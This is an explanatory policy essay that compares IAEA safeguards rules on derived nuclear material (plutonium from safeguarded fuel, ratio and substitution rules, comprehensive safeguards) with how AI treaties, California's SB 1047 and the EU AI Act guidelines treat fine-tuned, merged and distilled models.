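# Nuclear safeguards on derived material and supplier consent rights as a precedent for AI model derivatives

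## Nuclear supply rules and AI models built from other models

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to forbidden uses. The rules cover both the uranium or reactor that one country sells to another and the plutonium that the buyer later makes with it. Under its supply agreements, the United States can also approve or refuse some of what the buyer does with that plutonium.

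AI raises a similar problem, because developers routinely build new models out of existing ones. Several proposals for governing the most powerful AI systems borrow from the nuclear regime. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an international agency to monitor how states regulate advanced AI, together with an agreement that would deny the best chips to states outside the scheme. That plan is based on the computing power used in a model's original training, so it does not easily cover a model made from another model with little computing power. Under nuclear law, states have more than half a century of practice with duties that pass from an item to what people make from it.

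### Enrichment, plutonium and reprocessing

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. The US National Academies put the shares by weight at about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238. Uranium-235 splits easily when a neutron hits it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which keep the reaction going. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains. An enrichment plant raises the share by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it through long chains of centrifuges, each of which separates the isotopes a little further.

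*Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, gives 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 as the usual level for reactor fuel. Weapons typically need around 90 percent, which the same kind of machine can produce. Enriching a year's fuel for a large power reactor takes about 125,000 units of "separative work", the industry's measure of enrichment effort. Producing enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon takes 5,000 to 6,000 units. A plant that fuels a single reactor could therefore produce enough for more than twenty weapons a year if its operators rearranged it.

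Plutonium forms differently. Uranium-238 seldom splits in an ordinary reactor, but it does absorb neutrons. A nucleus that captures one becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. The change takes a few days, according to *Transforming a fertile nucleus into a fissile nucleus*, an explainer from the French nuclear physics institute IN2P3. Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium, whether or not its operator intends to, and burns part of it. *Plutonium*, an account by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes about a third of the heat from a common power reactor to plutonium that formed in the fuel.

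The rest comes out with the used fuel. Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that a large light-water reactor, the most common type, discharges about 30 tons of fuel a year containing 200 to 300 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets the "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, at 8 kilograms. The reactor therefore discharges at least 25 significant quantities a year.

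That plutonium is of no use to a weapon designer or a fuel manufacturer while it is still in the used fuel, though. It makes up about 1 percent of the material, and the fission products around it are so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control. Extracting it requires reprocessing, in which a plant dissolves the fuel rods in nitric acid and then separates the plutonium chemically, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes. The United States first did this during the Second World War for its bomb project, and eight other countries have since separated plutonium for weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium separation in nuclear power programs*. Some countries also reprocess civilian fuel to use the plutonium in reactors.

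Reprocessing shortens the time inspectors have to react. For planning purposes, the IAEA estimates that a state would need one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into finished weapon components, one to three weeks if the plutonium is already a pure compound, and seven to ten days if it is metal, assuming the state has already built and tested its plants. The IAEA classes nearly all plutonium, whatever its quality, as material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment or transmutation. The World Nuclear Association argues that plutonium from normal power-reactor fuel would make a hazardous and unreliable explosive, but accepts that it can explode.

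### The IAEA, the treaty and the suppliers

The legal framework is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which entered into force in 1970 and was extended indefinitely in 1995. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China). These states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. Every other party promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

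Article III of the treaty also requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, including inspections, on all "source or special fissionable material" in their peaceful nuclear activities. Source material is mainly natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, while special fissionable material means plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. The article bars all parties from supplying such material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce special fissionable material, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material involved comes under safeguards.

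According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, covering all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept such inspections and have only volunteered selected facilities for them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards on particular items.

In practice, safeguards resemble an audit. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports them, inspectors check the accounts against their own measurements, and seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's own figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, close to 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals. Safeguards are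 meant to deter states from diverting material by making early detection likely enough to be a risk. The IAEA cannot stop a diversion by force, but its Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council. Even detection depends on access. In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities.

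Suppliers still want conditions of their own because the standard comprehensive agreement has limits. It lasts only as long as the state stays in the NPT. It also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. And a state that wants to reprocess its used fuel under inspection does not need the IAEA's permission.

US law closes these gaps for American exports. The United States must have a "Section 123 agreement" with the buyer before any significant civil nuclear export. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer from the research service of the US Congress, lists what the agreement has to contain. The buyer may not use anything it receives for any military purpose, including in submarines. Safeguards on the supplied items continue permanently. The United States also holds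 consent rights, which let it approve or refuse later acts such as reprocessing the fuel or passing it on to another country.

### Making one AI model from another

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. A big model has hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, the model predicts the next small piece of a text (a "token"), and a program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Whoever holds the file can run the model, copy it or train it further. Unlike plutonium, the file can be given to someone else while the original holder keeps it.

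Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the process takes, written in FLOP. A common approximation for a model that uses all its weights on every token is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

Two of the six operations are used to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustments. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes just over 10^26 FLOP. Belfield wrote that 10^26 had become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny by 2024. Compute appeals to regulators because they can measure it in advance, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training. Training runs of that size also need large, visible data centers and scarce chips, so in Belfield's view an international regime could concentrate on five to ten companies.

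Little of this holds for the techniques that start from a finished model. Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, such as legal documents or conversations in which the model follows instructions well. The same formula applies, so a full fine-tune's share of the original compute equals its share of the original tokens. Training the trillion-weight model on 17 billion more tokens takes about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the original compute. Training it on 17 million more takes a millionth.

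Developers sometimes spend much more to modify a model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that turning its V3 base model into the reasoning model R1 had cost about $294,000 in computing, some 5 percent of the roughly $6 million cost of the base model. The cost of fine-tuning is a poor guide to its effect, because most of what a model learned in its original training stays in the weights, and fine-tuning can redirect it to a new purpose without repeating that training.

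Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually ones that other developers have fine-tuned from the same ancestor. The simplest method requires no training and averages each weight in one model with the corresponding weight in the other. For two models with a trillion weights each, this takes a few trillion operations, less than a ten-trillionth of the number used in the original training.

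Distillation does not require the first model's file. A developer sends questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to imitate its answers. Access to the teacher through an ordinary online service can be enough. The teacher uses about two operations per weight for each token it writes, and the student uses about six per weight for each token it learns from. With the trillion-weight teacher, a student a tenth of its size and 10 billion tokens of answers, the total is about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used to train the teacher. A hundred times as many answers would raise that share to between 2 and 3 percent.

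These sums leave out the student's earlier training, and students are often already capable models. When DeepSeek distilled R1 in early 2025, it used about 800,000 examples to train models that Alibaba and Meta had released. Each resulting model therefore drew on the work of two companies, DeepSeek and either Alibaba or Meta.

### A military fine-tune

Suppose a treaty covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A state declares one such model, the trillion-weight one above, and accepts inspection of it. The state's military then fine-tunes a copy of the declared weights on 17 billion tokens of targeting reports and intercepted messages, using a thousandth of the original compute. Does the treaty cover the fine-tuned model?

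If the threshold applies to each training run separately, the treaty would control the original model but not the military's more dangerous version, because the military's run used 10^23 FLOP, far below the threshold. The threshold would also fail at its purpose of catching powerful models, since the military's version builds on all the compute used to train the declared model. Uranium enrichment is a close parallel. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that a clandestine plant can be significantly smaller if it starts from reactor-grade uranium, because an earlier plant has already done much of the enrichment.

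The drafters could instead count compute cumulatively, adding the original training to whatever came later. The rule would then cover the military model, but also a hospital's version that summarizes patient notes and, if the developer has published the weights, every hobbyist's variant. An inspectorate built to watch ten companies would face many thousands of models. Cumulative counting also leaves unclear how to treat a distilled student, which contains none of the teacher's weights. The drafters would have to define whether the teacher's 10^26 FLOP count toward the student's total, because no measurement can decide it.

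Another approach is to apply the treaty to any model made from declared weights, regardless of the size of the later training run. This is closest to how nuclear rules treat plutonium from safeguarded fuel. But even this rule could leave out military models. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards apply to peaceful activities, the five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons programs outside inspection, and other states may withdraw material from safeguards for submarine fuel. If an AI treaty had similar exemptions, a military model fine-tuned from a declared one could count as its descendant and still be exempt.

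A derivative clause, a provision extending the duties on declared weights to models made from them, would therefore have to settle several questions that a compute threshold leaves open. It would need to define which models count as derived. A fine-tuned copy surely would, but so perhaps would a merge of five models of which only one was declared, or a model trained only on a declared model's answers. Inspectors would need a way to show that a model was derived from a declared one when the military denies it. The clause would have to say who holds the right to consent, whether the declaring state, the developer or a foreign supplier, and which acts need consent, such as fine-tuning for military use or passing the weights to an ally. It would also have to state when the duty ends, or that it never does, because people may still be copying and retraining a derived model long after the original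 has gone out of use.

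## How IAEA safeguards pass to material produced from safeguarded material

In the 1960s, the IAEA's member states faced a problem similar to the fine-tuning of an AI model for military use. A country could buy uranium under a promise of peaceful use, burn it in a reactor, and then argue that the promise did not cover the resulting plutonium because it had not existed when the two governments signed. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), usually known as INFCIRC/66/Rev.2, rules out that argument. It defines which material counts as produced from safeguarded material, how much of a mixed output counts, and when other material can take its place.

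The system grew in stages. The 1961 version covered reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, the material used and produced in them, and small research and development facilities. The IAEA's Board of Governors added larger reactors in 1964, rewrote the system in 1965, added reprocessing plants in 1966, and in 1968 added plants that convert nuclear material into other chemical forms or make it into fuel. The last two additions matter for plutonium, which normally has to pass through a reprocessing plant and then a fuel plant before a reactor can use it again.

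### The legal basis

The IAEA's right to safeguard produced material comes from its Statute, the treaty that founded the agency. Under Article XII.A.5, the IAEA may require a state to keep special fissionable material "recovered or produced as a by-product" in peaceful use "under continuing Agency safeguards". It may also approve the method by which a state reprocesses its used fuel, though only to prevent diversion and protect health and safety. If a state has more of this material than it needs for research and for the reactors it already has or is building, the IAEA may require it to deposit the excess with the agency. The agency must return the material promptly when the state wants it for a permitted use.

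Paragraph 16 of INFCIRC/66 advises drafters that it is "desirable" for safeguards agreements to continue safeguards on produced special fissionable material and on anything substituted for it. The wording is mild because, under paragraph 4, a clause binds a state only after the state and the IAEA have incorporated it into a safeguards agreement.

The IAEA's glossary groups these "item-specific" agreements by how they arise. Some cover material or equipment that a state obtains through the IAEA. In others, a supplier and its customer ask the IAEA to safeguard what the supplier has sold, often in place of the supplier's own inspectors. A state can also submit a facility of its own accord. All forbid using the listed items for any military purpose, and since 1975 they have also explicitly forbidden any use connected with making nuclear explosives.

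### Six routes into safeguards

Paragraph 19 lists how nuclear material comes under safeguards. Three ways are direct: the state received the material under an IAEA project (19(a)), the parties to a supply arrangement submitted it (19(b)), or the state submitted it alone (19(c)). The other three cover material that no supplier transferred.

Under paragraph 19(d), safeguards apply to anything that an operator has "produced, processed or used" in a safeguarded principal nuclear facility. The term covers reactors and plants that reprocess, enrich, process or fabricate nuclear material. A country that imports a reactor under safeguards and fuels it entirely with its own uranium must still accept safeguards on all the plutonium the reactor produces. Domestic uranium that only passes through a safeguarded fuel plant also comes under safeguards. For IAEA projects, safeguards apply even if the supplier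 provided only part of the facility, as long as the Board considers it "substantially" supplied.

Paragraph 19(e) covers material "produced in or by the use of safeguarded nuclear material". The word "in" covers plutonium that forms inside a rod of safeguarded uranium in a reactor. "By the use of" extends this to cases where an operator surrounds safeguarded fuel with rods of domestic uranium, and neutrons from the fuel turn some of the domestic uranium into plutonium. That plutonium doesn't come from the supplier's uranium, but it still falls under 19(e) because the operator used safeguarded fuel to make it.

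Fine-tuning and distillation differ in much the same way, since a distilled student contains none of the teacher's weights but is made using the teacher. A derivative clause modelled only on "produced in" would not cover distillation.

Paragraph 19(f) covers material that a state offers as a substitute for safeguarded material. All six routes apply to material that "is being or has been" supplied, produced or used in the relevant way. Plutonium from a safeguarded reactor therefore stays under safeguards after it leaves the reactor, until safeguards end under one of the termination rules. Under paragraph 28, the state generally cannot export the plutonium until the IAEA has arranged safeguards in the receiving country or has satisfied itself that equivalent ones will apply there.

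INFCIRC/66 also limits how often inspectors may visit. For reactors, the maximum number of routine inspections a year depends on the largest of three amounts: the material present, the material passing through, and the special fissionable material that the reactor could produce in a year. These amounts are measured in "effective kilograms", which count plutonium at its full weight and low-enriched uranium at a small fraction of its weight. A reactor with five tons of fuel enriched to 4 percent holds eight effective kilograms, which allows two inspections a year. If the reactor can also produce 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, the maximum rises to eight inspections.

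### Later generations of fuel

Plutonium that comes under safeguards through paragraph 19(e) is itself safeguarded nuclear material, so the paragraph applies again to whatever the state makes with it.

If a country imports safeguarded uranium and irradiates it in its own unsafeguarded reactor, safeguards cover the plutonium in the used fuel. If the country then separates that plutonium, mixes it with domestic uranium and loads the new fuel into a second domestic reactor, some of the domestic uranium turns into plutonium. Safeguards also cover this second generation, because the country produced it by using the first. INFCIRC/66 sets no limit on the number of generations, so the same applies to later ones, even if the imported uranium is by then in a waste store.

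This chain is the closest nuclear precedent for a model fine-tuned from a model that was fine-tuned from declared weights. The nuclear drafters recognized, however, that a small amount of supplied fuel could bring a whole national program under safeguards if every trace of it triggered them. They limited this effect by exempting small quantities and adding a rule for mixed reactor cores.

### Exemptions for small quantities

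Under paragraph 21, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt a limited amount of material. The limit for special fissionable material is one kilogram for the whole country. Plutonium counts at its full weight, while uranium counts for less the further it is from weapons grade. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and uranium below that level counts as its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. At 4 percent enrichment, 125 kilograms of uranium count as one kilogram. Less sensitive material has separate limits, such as 10 metric tons for natural uranium and 20 for thorium.

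Paragraph 22 exempts the output of very small reactors from safeguards. It covers plutonium made in the fuel of a reactor that produces no more than 100 grams a year. Such a reactor would need at least 80 years to make eight kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. The exemption also covers material produced in reactors with less than three megawatts of thermal power, as long as the country's exempted reactors total no more than six megawatts.

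The caps on national totals exist because several exempt stocks, each harmless alone, could add up to enough material for a weapon. An AI treaty might similarly exempt small derivatives to spare hospitals and hobbyists, but "small" would be hard to define. A fine-tune that takes a millionth of the original compute produces a model the same size as the original, with most of its abilities.

### The ratio rule

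Paragraph 23 deals with reactors that burn safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel together. Neutrons from one fuel rod readily enter another, so nobody can attribute each gram of plutonium to a particular rod's neutrons. The rule uses the composition of the core instead:

ratio = fissionable isotopes in safeguarded material ÷ all fissionable isotopes in the reactor.

If the ratio is below 0.3, that fraction of the plutonium is under safeguards and the rest is exempt. If it is 0.3 or more, all of the plutonium is under safeguards. The IAEA recalculates the ratio each time the operator changes the fuel.

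A reactor core might hold 200 kilograms of fissionable isotopes and produce 40 kilograms of plutonium. If 50 kilograms of the isotopes are in safeguarded fuel, the ratio is 0.25 and safeguards cover 10 kilograms of the plutonium. If 70 kilograms are in safeguarded fuel, the ratio is 0.35 and safeguards cover all 40 kilograms.

With 59 kilograms of safeguarded isotopes in the core, the ratio is 0.295 and 11.8 kilograms of plutonium are safeguarded. One more kilogram brings the ratio to the 0.3 threshold and puts another 28.2 kilograms of plutonium under safeguards, enough for three significant quantities. An operator who wants to keep plutonium free of inspection therefore has a reason to spread safeguarded fuel across reactors. With two reactors like the one above and 100 kilograms of safeguarded isotopes, loading 50 kilograms into each puts 20 of the 80 kilograms of plutonium under safeguards,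 while loading all 100 into one reactor puts 40 kilograms under safeguards. INFCIRC/66 does not explain why the threshold is 0.3.

The ratio also affects whether safeguards cover more or less material with each generation, so the outcome depends on how the state uses the material. Suppose the state separates the 10 covered kilograms from the first example and loads them into another unsafeguarded reactor with 200 kilograms of fissionable isotopes in total. (For simplicity, count all the plutonium as fissionable isotopes.) The ratio is now 0.05, so if this reactor also makes 40 kilograms of new plutonium, only two are covered. If the state repeated the process with those two kilograms, safeguards would cover only 0.4 kilograms of the third generation, which the state could ask to have exempted as a small quantity. But if the state instead loads the original 10 kilograms into a small core with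 30 kilograms of fissionable isotopes in total, the ratio is one third and everything the core produces is covered.

The exemption in paragraph 23 does not cover plutonium produced in a reactor that is itself under safeguards. It applies to material that would be subject to safeguards "pursuant only to paragraph 19(e)", meaning only because of the fuel, and plutonium from a safeguarded reactor is also covered by 19(d). If the example core contained no safeguarded fuel but sat in a safeguarded reactor, the ratio would be zero and all 40 kilograms would still be covered. The distinction makes sense because a fuel supplier may have contributed a quarter of the fissionable isotopes, whereas a reactor supplier has provided the equipment used to produce all the plutonium. The AI counterpart of a safeguarded reactor would be a data center sold on condition of inspection, with the duty attached to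 every model trained there.

A percentage threshold, such as covering a merged model if declared models supplied at least 30 percent of it, would suit merged models poorly. Developers can record the proportions in which they average the weights, but those proportions do not measure how much each model contributed to what the merged model can do. The nuclear threshold is based on fissionable isotopes, the part of the fuel that keeps the reaction going. The rule for shares below the threshold transfers even less well. A state can set aside 10 kilograms of plutonium out of 40 for inspection, but a merged model works only as a whole, so the state cannot put a quarter of it under inspection and use the rest freely.

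### Blending and substitution

Safeguarded and unsafeguarded material can also mix in a reprocessing plant. If the plant is not itself under safeguards, the state and the IAEA may agree on special arrangements set out in an annex to INFCIRC/66. Where possible, the operator measures the safeguarded part separately. Otherwise, safeguards procedures apply to everything processed between two cleanings of the equipment. The state and the IAEA then choose which of the output material will stay under safeguards, allowing for processing losses, and do not need to identify the atoms that were originally safeguarded.

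A second annex, on deliberate blending at plants that make fuel, also uses the figure of 0.3. The whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded part supplies at least that share of the fissionable isotopes and blending enriches the unsafeguarded part. Otherwise, the state must keep a smaller amount under safeguards, calculated by a formula that accounts for quality.

For two batches of plutonium, the formula multiplies weight by the square of the share of fissionable isotopes, because plutonium is a mixture of isotopes that do not all split readily. Suppose a plant blends 10 kilograms of safeguarded plutonium, 80 percent of it fissionable isotopes, with 40 kilograms of unsafeguarded plutonium at 60 percent. The safeguarded batch supplies eight of the 32 kilograms of fissionable isotopes, a ratio of 0.25, so the formula applies. It gives 10 × 0.8², or 6.4, for the original batch. The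 blend is 64 percent fissionable isotopes, so each kilogram of it counts for 0.64², or about 0.41. The state therefore has to keep about 15.6 kilograms of the blend under safeguards, more than the original 10 because the safeguarded plutonium has been diluted. When uranium and plutonium are blended, safeguards cover everything until someone separates the two again, and then apply to whichever part had them before.

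Paragraph 26(d) lets a state free safeguarded material from safeguards altogether by substituting other material, if the IAEA agrees. The substitute must be the same element and not already under safeguards. It must contain at least the same weight of fissionable isotopes, at a similar or higher concentration. To release 10 kilograms of plutonium that is 70 percent fissionable isotopes, a state must offer plutonium with at least seven kilograms of such isotopes, also at around 70 percent or better. Twenty kilograms at 35 percent would contain enough fissionable isotopes, but their concentration would be too low. The one exception to the same-element rule is that the IAEA can accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent.

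Paragraph 19(f) then places the substitute under safeguards, and 19(e) covers whatever the state makes with it. Safeguards now apply to material with no physical connection to the original supply. Substitution can also be temporary. Paragraph 25 lets a state place equivalent material under safeguards while safeguarded fuel is away for reprocessing. For up to six months, the state may instead substitute for the plutonium in that fuel with uranium enriched to at least 90 percent, containing a weight of uranium-235 equal to that of the plutonium.

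Substitution works because one kilogram of plutonium is as good as another of the same composition, and the amount under safeguards does not fall. AI models are not interchangeable in this way, since two models with the same number of weights may differ greatly in what they can do. A treaty that let states swap models would need some measure of equivalence. Even then, a swap would not limit the number of copies outside control, because a state could easily copy a model before offering it.

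### Comprehensive safeguards

For most countries, this tracing has become largely unnecessary for inspection. In 1971, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force, the IAEA's Board approved a different model agreement, published as INFCIRC/153. Its first two paragraphs apply safeguards to all nuclear material in peaceful use, as the treaty requires, including material in activities that the state controls abroad. The safeguards apply whether the material is imported, domestic or a mixture.

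In the mixed core above, all 40 kilograms of plutonium are covered, whichever fuel produced them. Inspectors still need to know how much plutonium the reactor has made, and they still watch for secret production, such as the irradiation of undeclared uranium in a declared reactor. But they no longer need the ratio to decide which part of the output they may inspect. According to the IAEA's glossary, substitution has no role either, because a state has no other peaceful material outside safeguards to offer in exchange.

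The table applies both systems to the example reactor, assuming that the state uses it only for peaceful purposes and claims no small-quantity exemption.

| Reactor and fuel | Plutonium covered under item-specific safeguards | Plutonium covered under comprehensive safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafeguarded reactor, 25 percent of isotopes safeguarded | 10 kg | 40 kg |
| Unsafeguarded reactor, 35 percent of isotopes safeguarded | 40 kg | 40 kg |
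| Safeguarded reactor, only domestic fuel | 40 kg | 40 kg |
| Domestic reactor and fuel, neither submitted to safeguards | 0 kg | 40 kg |

The last row shows the largest difference. Under an item-specific agreement, a state can build a second nuclear program alongside the inspected one, with separate reactors and uranium, and the plutonium it produces never comes under safeguards. Hiding such a program would breach a comprehensive agreement.

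Under comprehensive safeguards, the full inspection procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. They do not yet apply to uranium in a mine or an ore-processing plant. Inspectors can check whether the uranium is pure enough by examining it in its current state.

It is hard to know whether a state's declared inventory is complete. In some states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA discovered undeclared nuclear material and activities at unreported locations. From 1993, it developed stronger methods for checking whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997, its Board approved a model "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and access in states that choose to adopt it. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force, the IAEA could conclude for 2024 only that declared material remained in peaceful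 activities. It reached the same limited conclusion for another 61 states, where it was still evaluating possible undeclared material.

A right to inspect everything is also of little use when a government keeps inspectors out. The IAEA (2026) told its Board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters story published in November, cites a confidential IAEA report that Iran had not let inspectors visit an enrichment plant or see its design plans.

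### Jurisdiction by descent and by inventory

Under INFCIRC/66, IAEA safeguards cover plutonium mostly because an operator made it from or with safeguarded material, or in a safeguarded plant. Under INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, so they cover any plutonium in peaceful use there, wherever it came from.

The facility route in paragraph 19(d) works partly like an inventory and partly by history. It covers everything inside a safeguarded reactor, regardless of origin. Once plutonium has left, the route still covers it because the operator made it in that reactor.

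The IAEA still applies safeguards under item-specific agreements only in India, Israel and Pakistan. Its findings for these countries cover the material, facilities and other items under safeguards, not each country's nuclear activities as a whole. Many other countries signed item-specific agreements before they accepted comprehensive ones. A protocol can suspend the older agreement for as long as the IAEA applies safeguards under the newer one.

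In countries with comprehensive agreements, what material was produced from still matters, though not for the IAEA's right to inspect. Suppliers with consent rights keep their own records of material subject to their conditions. A state that wants to withdraw material from safeguards for a military use such as submarine fuel must also make clear that this would not break an earlier promise to use the material only peacefully. Whether such a promise applies depends on how the state obtained the material.

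A derivative clause in an AI treaty would cover a model because of its descent from declared weights. The alternative would be to require states to declare every model above a certain threshold, whoever built it and whatever its source. This would remove the need for tracing only if inspectors could check the threshold by examining the model itself. They can count the weights in a file and test what the model does, but they cannot determine from the file how much compute was used to train it. To apply the 10^26 FLOP threshold to a fine-tuned model, they would therefore have to find out which model it came from and how much compute that model took, so this rule would also depend on descent.

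The inventory would also have to be complete, and models are easier to hide than plutonium. A state needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to produce separated plutonium, but it can copy model weights it already has onto a few drives. If safeguards followed descent, inspectors would not have to count every model in the country, but they would have to prove where each covered model came from. The clause would not cover a model that the state had secretly trained from scratch.

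## Which AI models the law counts as derived from another model

Lawmakers in California, New York, Washington and Brussels have already decided when one AI model counts as derived from another. Most of their definitions depend on training compute but differ on whose compute to count, so the same model can fall well below the threshold in one law and far above it in another.

A set of test models makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a company trains a base model with two trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens, using 2×10^26 FLOP. Other companies then make four models from it:

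- a fine-tune that takes 10^23 FLOP, enough for about eight billion tokens of new text
- a model that continues the base model's training for another 8×10^25 FLOP, or 40 percent of the original compute
- a merge that averages the base model's weights with those of somebody else's small fine-tune of it, which takes almost no compute
- a distilled student with 100 billion weights, trained from scratch with 5×10^24 FLOP

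A fifth of the student's training text is unpublished answers that the base model generated. At two operations per weight per token, generating them took another 6.7×10^24 FLOP, more than the student's training used.

Some of the laws also set limits in dollars. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, training the base model cost about $280 million, the continued training $110 million, the student $7 million and the fine-tune $140,000.

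### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month, but its definition of a derivative is still worth studying because the drafters tried to list every kind. The legislation database AGORA reproduces the final text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

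The bill applied to any "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The developer had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care that it did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Many of these duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which were unmodified copies, copies modified in ways unrelated to fine-tuning, copies fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, and copies combined with other software. A copy fine-tuned with 3×10^25 operations or more became a covered model itself, and whoever made it took on a developer's duties.

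A late change to the wording complicates this scheme. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers a version with no cost condition for fine-tunes. The final text counts only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. This makes sense for large fine-tunes, since it keeps small companies from becoming developers by accident. But the same condition also appears in the definition of a derivative. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3×10^25 operations. At the prices above, only fine-tunes that used between about 7×10^24 and 3×10^25 FLOP qualify, which excludes the $140,000 fine-tune.

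This looks like a drafting error, because cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The bill partly addressed the risk by requiring the developer's safety protocol to assess "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning at any price. But a court deciding whether a cheaply fine-tuned model was itself a derivative would have had to choose between the wording and its apparent purpose.

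The merge probably would have been a derivative, since averaging weights changes a copy of the model without exposing it to new data. Oddly, a company could have made a fine-tune using little compute that was not a derivative, then produced a derivative by averaging it with the base model. The distilled student was in neither category, because it is not a copy of the base model and its own training compute is far below 10^26.

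### The European Union's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "providers" of "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is usually the company that develops a model and places it on the European market. It must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that pose "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

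The EU AI Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company in principle becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

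A third of the base model's training compute is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. The continued training exceeds this threshold, but the fine-tune, at 0.05% of the original compute, is far below it. The company that continued the training becomes a provider, and the Commission presumes that the modified model poses systemic risk because the base model already did. The company must notify the Commission and assess the modified model's risks.

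The Commission set the threshold as a share of the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute. With a fixed threshold, a company modifying a large model would reach it after less training text than one modifying a small model. Both companies reach the relative threshold after training on roughly a third as much text as the original training used.

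A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot estimate the figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff instead, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. That is a twentieth of the cutoff that would apply if the base model's compute were known. Whether a modifier counts as a provider might therefore depend on whether the original company has published its compute figure.

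Estimates also have a tolerance of 30 percent. The company that used 8×10^25 FLOP could stay within that margin by reporting 6.5×10^25, which is just short of a third. The tolerance covers only what the company considers its best estimate, so a company may not pick the lowest figure, but a regulator might find it hard to prove that it had.

The larger problem is that compute is a weak measure of how much a model has changed. If another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, at about 5 percent of V3's training cost, the modification would probably have fallen far below the one-third threshold. Because that threshold is only indicative, the European Commission can still apply the general test of significant change. It has also said that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it may change its approach as companies spend more on them. Its *General FAQ* presents the threshold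 as deliberately high, so that most developers can build on existing models without becoming providers.

Even above the threshold, a modifier must document only the modification and its training data. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But they set out the basis on which the Commission enforces the Act, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

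### Synthetic data and merged weights

Under the EU guidelines, a developer checking whether a new model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must include the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written, if that data is not publicly accessible. This includes discarded data, so if a teacher model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

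The student's own training used 5×10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The base model used another 6.7×10^24 FLOP to write the answers, which brings the total to about 1.2×10^25, so the Act presumes systemic risk. With models of these sizes, the student would cross the threshold once the base model's answers made up more than 15 percent of its training text. If the developer discarded nine answers for each one it kept, that share would fall to 1.5 percent.

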